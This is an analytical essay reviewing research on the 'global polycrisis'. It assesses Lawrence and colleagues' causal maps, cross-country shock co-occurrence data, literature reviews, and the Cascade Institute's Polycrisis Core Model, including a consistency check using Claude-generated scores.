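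International cooperation is one of the main buffers against crises spreading, and "Global polycrisis" describes in its second stage how that cooperation could weaken. Whether it is weakening faster than new buffers appear is an empirical question that can't be settled from the diagrams.

### Why crises might coincide

Feedback can make crises worse, but it doesn't by itself explain why several would arrive together. Lawrence and colleagues compare global systems to metronomes that share a tempo but start out of step on a sliding platform. Each metronome moves the platform, which pushes the others. When two happen to align, their stronger combined push draws in the rest until all swing in unison. The platform is the conduit, and kinetic energy is the vector.

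Janzwood and Homer-Dixon used the same analogy in 2022 but gave synchronization a larger role. They treated a polycrisis as having the properties of systemic risks plus synchronization, which they argued makes risks "go critical" at the same time or in quick succession. The 2024 definition requires only that the crises be entangled.

The analogy can't be taken literally, since metronomes can synchronize because each has a regular beat, and wars, pandemics and bank failures have none. The article allows for looser senses of "synchronization", such as investors all selling at once or events that follow closely on one another. In the loosest sense, even a coincidence would count.

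"Global polycrisis" attributes the synchronization of crises partly to common stresses and elsewhere to feedbacks. Common stresses build up over decades, so they could explain why several systems are fragile in the same decade, but not why those systems fail in the same year. A common trigger or a domino effect would better explain the timing.

Lawrence and colleagues cite radical, simultaneous changes in five global systems as evidence of common stresses. The Earth's environment is leaving the relatively stable conditions of the Holocene, the period since the last ice age. The energy system is moving away from fossil fuels. A multipolar order is replacing American leadership, and neoliberal economics is giving way to more state direction and trade within blocs. Artificial intelligence is transforming the information system, and the authors call its effects on employment, decision-making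 and security unclear but likely unprecedented.

The list in "Global polycrisis" doesn't identify any stress that all five systems share. Most of its examples show stresses in one system creating stresses in another, so they support the case for interacting stresses better than the case for common ones. Steel, cement, plastic and fertilizer production and nearly all long-distance transport still depend on fossil fuels, so problems in energy spread to food, transport and the economy. Rivalry between great powers could also hold back cooperation on cleaner energy.

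"Global polycrisis" also draws on adaptive cycle theory, which C. S. Holling developed in ecology. As firms compete to be efficient, the parts of a system become more specialized and tightly connected. The system grows more productive but also more rigid, which leaves it prone to breakdown and reorganization. Lawrence and colleagues think the energy, food and financial systems may all be near this point, so a breakdown in one could trigger breakdowns in the others.

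"Global polycrisis" gives no measure of rigidity, and its theory has no timetable. It's also unclear which stage the energy system is in, since the article describes it as both increasingly rigid and already undergoing radical change. Both could be true if different parts of the system are at different stages, but then it's harder to say that whole systems have aligned.

### Counting arrows on a map

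"Global polycrisis" uses its diagrams to rank crises as well as to illustrate them. Each stress, trigger or crisis is a node, and each arrow is a causal link. Nodes with many outgoing arrows are influential, and nodes with many incoming arrows are vulnerable. On the timeline, the pandemic is highly influential and inflation is particularly vulnerable. Many of the loops pass through nationalism and anti-globalization, so Lawrence and colleagues expect people's ideological reactions to strongly affect what happens next.

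The layout may account for part of this ranking. Arrows on a timeline can't point backwards, so an early event such as the pandemic has more chances for outgoing arrows than incoming ones. The ranking also depends on the choice of nodes. If an analyst split inflation into food prices and energy prices, its arrows would be split between them, and neither node might look especially vulnerable.

A count of arrows also can't show how causes combine. In the guide, Lawrence and colleagues distinguish an outcome that any of several causes could produce alone from one that needs all of them together. If broken supply chains and the war were each enough to cause high inflation, inflation would have been high even without the war. If both were necessary, preventing the war would have prevented the high inflation. The map looks the same in both cases, which Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge when they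 recommend further research.

The World Economic Forum has published network maps of global risks since 2007. Its 2023 report ranked state collapse, the erosion of social cohesion, supply-chain collapse, interstate conflict and the cost of living as the most connected risks. Lawrence and colleagues object that the maps show correlations rather than causes and leave out cases where one risk makes another less likely. Each map also covers only a single moment and relies on surveys of leaders and experts in business. Scientists who assessed the same risks generally judged them more likely and more harmful than the respondents did. Respondents may also favour whatever is in the news. Only four of the top ten risks in the 2023 report were still in the top ten a year later.

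These are good objections, but several also apply to the authors' own maps. Their loops leave out dampening, much as the Forum's maps leave out negative correlations. The arrows do represent causes, but the authors decide where to draw them. The guide lets analysts use surveys, expert opinion and "intuitions" as well as data, and choose nodes according to the part of the story they want to tell. This is reasonable for generating hypotheses, but a ranking based on such a map partly reflects the mapmaker's judgement.

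Rocha and colleagues at least required one supporting paper for every link. Polycrisis researchers could adopt the same rule, though they might have trouble meeting it. In *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis*, Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues (2025) screened 2,299 publications and analysed 59 in detail. Many of these named climate change, health and inequality as parts of the polycrisis, but the interactions between the crises "remain underexplored".

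## Evidence for a worsening polycrisis, and the research the authors call for

Lawrence and colleagues claim that the world is in a global polycrisis and that it is getting worse. Their argument has four steps:

1. Several global crises are under way.
2. These crises cause or worsen one another.
3. Denser global connections and a less stable Earth system make such links stronger than they used to be.
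4. The world is therefore in a polycrisis, and it is worsening.

For the first step, they list the after-effects of Covid-19, high inflation combined with low growth, volatile food and energy markets, conflict between authoritarian states and the democratic West, civil unrest and extreme weather. Few would deny that these did a lot of harm in the early 2020s. On the second step, they write that the crises are "certainly interconnected, although exactly how remains unclear". Most of their figures concern the third step.

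### What the figures measure

| Evidence | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Air freight | Sixfold rise from 1980 to 2020, to 180 billion ton-kilometres a year | Goods moved by air |
| Air passengers | Nearly threefold rise from 1980 to 2020, to 1.8 billion a year | Journeys |
| Internet use | From almost nobody in 1980 to 60% of humanity in 2020 | Access to a network |
| Merchandise trade | Twelvefold rise from 1980 to 2022, to nearly $25 trillion a year | Value at current prices |
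| Container traffic in ports | More than tripled from 2000 to 2020, to almost 800 million standard containers a year | Goods moved by sea |
| Earth's energy imbalance | 1.36 watts per square metre | Heat arriving minus heat leaving |
| Warming | 0.18°C per decade in 1970–2010, and a forecast 0.27°C in 2010–2040 | Temperature trend |
| Animal-borne viruses | Nine outbreaks listed since 2002, from SARS to Marburg | Notable outbreaks |

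The trade figure includes inflation. American consumer prices rose about three and a half times between 1980 and 2022, and after adjusting for that, the value of trade grew a little over threefold. The passenger figure understates growth because it comes from 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. Airlines carried about 4.5 billion passengers in 2019.

The authors compare the energy imbalance to nearly a million Hiroshima bombs exploding in the atmosphere every day. The arithmetic is right. An imbalance of 1.36 watts per square metre over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres comes to about 6 × 10¹⁹ joules a day, and the bomb released about 6 × 10¹³. But the oceans absorb roughly nine-tenths of this heat, so very little of it stays in the atmosphere.

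The list of outbreaks is the weakest evidence. The authors say that outbreaks have become more severe and more frequent since HIV appeared, but HIV has killed more than 40 million people, probably more than all the later outbreaks on the list combined. Laboratories also detect outbreaks today that they would once have missed.

None of these figures measures an interaction between crises. Trade and travel figures show how much moves along the conduits, not whether it spreads a crisis or relieves one. The authors infer the danger from the idea that uniform, densely connected systems are prone to abrupt change. They add that uniformity and connection encourage each other, since global markets spread the same seeds, financial instruments and operating systems, and standardized parts are easier to connect. This is a good reason to expect stronger links, but the authors don't observe them directly.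 Their closest evidence is the claim that warming makes outbreaks of animal viruses more likely, which concerns the chance of a future trigger.

### Kluth's objection

The columnist Andreas Kluth objected in 2023 that the world has seen intersecting crises before and so doesn't need a new concept for them. Lawrence and colleagues agree that the current polycrisis isn't the first. In the 1970s, conflicts in the Middle East led to energy shortages that interacted with inflation and low growth. In 2008–09, the financial crisis coincided with tight oil supplies and long-term stresses on food production, and together these led to bankruptcies, higher food prices and unrest. The authors concede that some people may not consider either episode truly global.

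These precedents make the concept more useful, because researchers need several cases to learn how polycrises begin and end. They give less support to the claim that things are getting worse. Lawrence and colleagues look back only half a century, which leaves out the two world wars, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Great Depression. They may be right that the present polycrisis has unprecedented causes, but that doesn't show that it does more harm than earlier ones.

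The authors also think that crises are becoming larger, more frequent and more likely to coincide. They call these trends amplification, acceleration and synchronization. They illustrate the first two with a drawing of a wave that grows taller and faster, but it contains no data. A proper test would need a long record of events in many countries.

### Counting shocks that coincide

Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, assembled such a record for 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. They sorted shocks into six categories: climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict-related. They took data on floods, earthquakes and industrial accidents from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, which includes events that kill at least 10 people, affect at least 100, or lead to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Data on food-production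 failures, disease outbreaks, financial crises, terrorist attacks and armed conflicts came from other datasets.

For each country and year, the researchers counted every pair of different shocks. A country with a flood, a currency crisis and a terrorist attack in 1991 would add three pairs. They compared the total with a theoretical maximum in which every country suffers every type of shock every year.

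Co-occurrence rose worldwide until 2000. Asia peaked near 1.75% of the maximum and the other regions at 0.5–1%. After 2000, co-occurrence fell steadily everywhere except in the Middle East and Africa, where it levelled off.

The percentages look small because the maximum is very high. Delannoy and colleagues list 36 types of shock, which can form 630 pairs. If each region's maximum covers only its own countries, 1.75% is about 11 pairs per country, roughly the number that five different types of shock in one year would produce.

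Counting pairs also magnifies changes in reporting. If better records raised the number of types reported in a country from three to five, the number of pairs would rise from three to ten. Delannoy and colleagues think that more systematic reporting in EM-DAT explains the trend after 2000. That could explain why an artificial rise ended, but it doesn't easily explain a fall. Part of the fall may come from the data on food production, which stop in 2013. Their absence removes four types of shock and cuts the possible pairs from 630 to 496. Unless the researchers lowered the maximum to match, co-occurrence would seem to fall even if nothing had changed.

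The three most frequent pairs all include terrorist attacks, the most common type of shock. Without terrorism, the most frequent pair is a flood and a currency crisis. Common events will often fall in the same year by chance, though a flood may occasionally weaken a currency. The counts don't include an estimate of how many pairs would occur by chance, and Delannoy and colleagues warn that co-occurrence doesn't imply causation.

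They left out severity because the records were inconsistent, so a flood that killed ten people counts as much as one that killed thousands. They left slow stresses for later work, and their data don't cover social unrest, migration or trade conflicts. The record ends just before the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. It also misses links between countries, so if a war in one country raised bread prices in another, the two events wouldn't form a pair.

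The results are still good evidence against the idea that shocks have coincided increasingly often everywhere. They are also weaker evidence against Lawrence and colleagues' claim that crises are synchronizing, at least for shocks within countries in the two decades before the pandemic. Delannoy and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the assumption of a uniform rise in "crisis entanglement", but they measured how often shocks coincided, not the strength of causal links between them. Those links could strengthen while coincidences become rarer, for example if there were fewer shocks but each had wider effects.

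### What polycrisis researchers study

In their review of 59 publications, Rakowski and colleagues also looked at how scholars study the links between crises. Most described the links in prose. Only a handful mapped them, including "Global polycrisis", and one used a system dynamics model, which simulates how quantities such as population and pollution affect one another over time. Thirty publications named causes of the polycrisis, mostly based on their authors' own interpretation rather than systematic analysis. Thirty-two proposed remedies, but only five publications considered whether a remedy might make another crisis worse.

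Rakowski and colleagues found wide agreement that crises are entangled, but this is weak evidence for the second step of the argument. They included only publications that covered at least three global crises and analysed their components or causes, which favours authors who already think in terms of a polycrisis. At least 11 of the 59 publications expressed anticapitalist, antiglobalist or Marxist views, and none came from a clearly libertarian or capitalist perspective. Scholars also tended to name crises that were in the news at the time.

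But the review probably understates what researchers know. Its search terms were "polycrisis" and its synonyms, which economists who study bank failures or political scientists who study drought and war seldom use. Their work likely contains much of the evidence about particular pairs of crises.

Brosig (2025), in *How do crises spread?*, assumes that crises don't spread automatically and proposes conditions under which they do. One is functional dependence, where one system can't work properly without another. The 2008 financial crisis spread to the rest of the economy because businesses depend on banks, and it spread fastest to countries with liberalized financial sectors. A fragile system can fall into crisis at a lower level of dependence than a robust one. Brosig also expects the effects of a single large shock to fade with distance from it, unless the damage is irreversible or the crisis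 reinforces itself, as an epidemic does.

Brosig thinks the war in Ukraine, climate change and Covid-19 arose largely separately and became connected later. This fits the 2024 definition, which doesn't require one crisis to have started the others.

Brosig also asks why many crises don't spread. Governments respond fastest when the harm is immediate and the remedy is cheap and quick, which helps explain why they rescued banks within weeks but have acted slowly on climate change. Brosig doesn't test these ideas, but researchers could, for example by comparing how far the same banking crisis spread in countries that differed in their dependence on finance.

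### The research agenda and the policy lessons

Lawrence and colleagues want researchers to combine several approaches. Researchers would use complexity science to help explain why systems tip from one state to another, and network science to describe how systems connect and how a failure in one network affects another. They would use process tracing, a method of historical analysis, to look for evidence of each step between a cause and its supposed effect. To test whether a war caused a bread riot abroad, for example, a researcher could check whether grain shipments stopped, whether bakers then raised prices and whether the rioters complained about bread. The authors also call for valid and reliable measures of the main variables, which both their own maps and the World Economic Forum's maps lack.

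Lawrence and colleagues draw three lessons for policy. The first is to consider how crises interact instead of treating each one alone, especially when a remedy for one might worsen another. For example, growing crops for biofuel to cut emissions can take land away from food.

The second lesson is to change the structure of systems as well as to respond to events. Governments can add buffers, reduce connections at weak points and value resilience alongside efficiency. The authors' examples include stricter rules for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, communication networks that keep working during a power cut, and protection against harvest failures in several major grain regions at once. These measures cost money even in normal years, and the authors don't estimate how much spending on resilience is worthwhile.

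The third lesson is to look for points where a small action could have a large effect. Electric cars are a common example, because higher sales bring down the cost of batteries, which raises sales further. But Lawrence and colleagues argue that nonlinearity makes it hard to predict which policies will matter and when. A government can't easily use such a point if it doesn't know where the point is or which way the system will tip.

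In August 2024, seven months after the article appeared, Lawrence, Shipman, Janzwood and six colleagues set out gaps and priorities for the field in *Polycrisis Research and Action Roadmap*. They consulted widely among researchers and practitioners, and aim to make polycrisis analysis a recognized field of knowledge and practice. Other researchers have started to develop methods. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* (2025), for example, uses two recent global food and energy crises to build a way of assessing systemic risk.

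### The Polycrisis Core Model

The Cascade Institute has since built a model of how global systems might fit together in 2040. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 11 systems, each with three to five possible states. Health, for example, can have a low, medium or high burden of disease. A scenario combines one state from each system, so there are 4.05 million possible scenarios. Janzwood co-wrote the 2025 results and contributed judgements to the next version.

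The team assigned 1,832 scores, from −3 (strongly inhibits) to +3 (strongly promotes), for how each state of one system would affect each state of every other system. The more confident the team was in an effect, the further its score is from zero. A state's scores for its effects on the states of any one other system must add up to zero.

The team then uses cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in the early 2000s, to search for scenarios in which every system is already in the state that the other systems most strongly promote. They call these scenarios consistent and treat them as attractors, the bottoms of basins.

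Homer-Dixon (2026), in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, works through a small example. Systems 1 and 2 each have states A and B, and system 3 has states A, B and C. The starting scenario is 1B, 2A, 3C. The table gives the total support each state receives from the other systems.

| State | Support at the start (1B, 2A, 3C) | Support after system 1 moves to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 3 | 3 |
| 1B | −3 | −3 |
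| 2A | 1 | 3 |
| 2B | −1 | −3 |
| 3A | 2 | 1 |
| 3B | −2 | −3 |
| 3C | 0 | 2 |

At the start, system 1 is in state B, although A scores six points higher given the states of the other systems. System 3 is in state C, although A scores two points higher. The method moves system 1 to A because its gap is larger. This changes the scores for system 3's states, and C now scores highest. Every system is now in its highest-scoring state, so the scenario is consistent.

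Where the scenario ends up depends on the rule for changing systems. With the same scores, changing system 3 first leads to 1B, 2A, 3A, which is also consistent. If both systems change at once, the scenario returns to its starting point after two steps and never settles. This matters when comparing versions of the model, because the 2025 results came from changing systems simultaneously, whereas version 3.0 changes one system at a time and rules out impossible jumps.

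| Version | Consistent scenarios | Drawn to the largest basin | Drawn to collapse | Drawn to the "Hope attractor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 11 | 1.0 million | 540,000 | About 10,000 |
| April 2026 | 11 | 1.7 million | 688,000 | 52,000 |
| August 2026 | 10 | 1.8 million | 677,000 | About 67,000 |

In the latest figures, from Homer-Dixon's *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (2026), the present world moves to a "Deterioration" attractor without intervention. In version 3.0, the largest basin combined illiberal democracy, rival blocs, civil and proxy wars, low growth and high inequality. The Hope attractor has strong democracies, little violence, low inequality and breakthroughs in food and clean energy, but the world still warms by 2.5–4°C by 2100.

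These counts aren't probabilities, because they give every combination of states equal weight, even odd ones, and depend on how the team divided up the possibilities. Only one of the five political states is a strong democracy and one of the five conflict states is low violence, so combinations that resemble the Hope attractor are bound to be rare. Homer-Dixon reports that one starting point in the Hope attractor's basin is only four steps from the present, but a single step can mean reducing the world's burden of disease from medium to low.

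The model quantifies the width and depth of each basin, which the 2024 article did not do. A basin's width is the number of scenarios that end in it, and its depth is the total support for its states. In version 3.0, the Hope attractor scores 85 for depth, compared with 103 for collapse and 66 for the largest basin. But these numbers summarize the team's judgements and don't measure how quickly any real system recovers from a shock. The model also has no separate trigger events, so it can't be used to test the stress-trigger-crisis model.

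Homer-Dixon goes too far in calling the Hope attractor "neither speculative nor aspirational". People who believe that good things go together will score democracy as promoting peace, peace as promoting growth and growth as promoting health. Such scores tend to produce one stable world in which nearly everything goes well and another in which nearly everything goes badly. Homer-Dixon and colleagues hope that scoring errors are mostly unbiased and cancel out, but errors caused by a shared belief wouldn't.

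As a check, the team had Anthropic's AI model Claude produce its own matrix. Homer-Dixon reports that 40% of its scores were identical to the team's and 86% were within one point. Claude's matrix gave six attractors, one of them nearly identical to the Hope attractor. This suggests the result doesn't depend on a few unusual scores. The check wasn't independent, though, because the team had taught Claude the model's structure, and Claude had probably learned from much of the same literature. The institute plans to publish the matrix with a justification for every score, so that researchers who disagree can enter their own scores and see whether the Hope attractor still appears.
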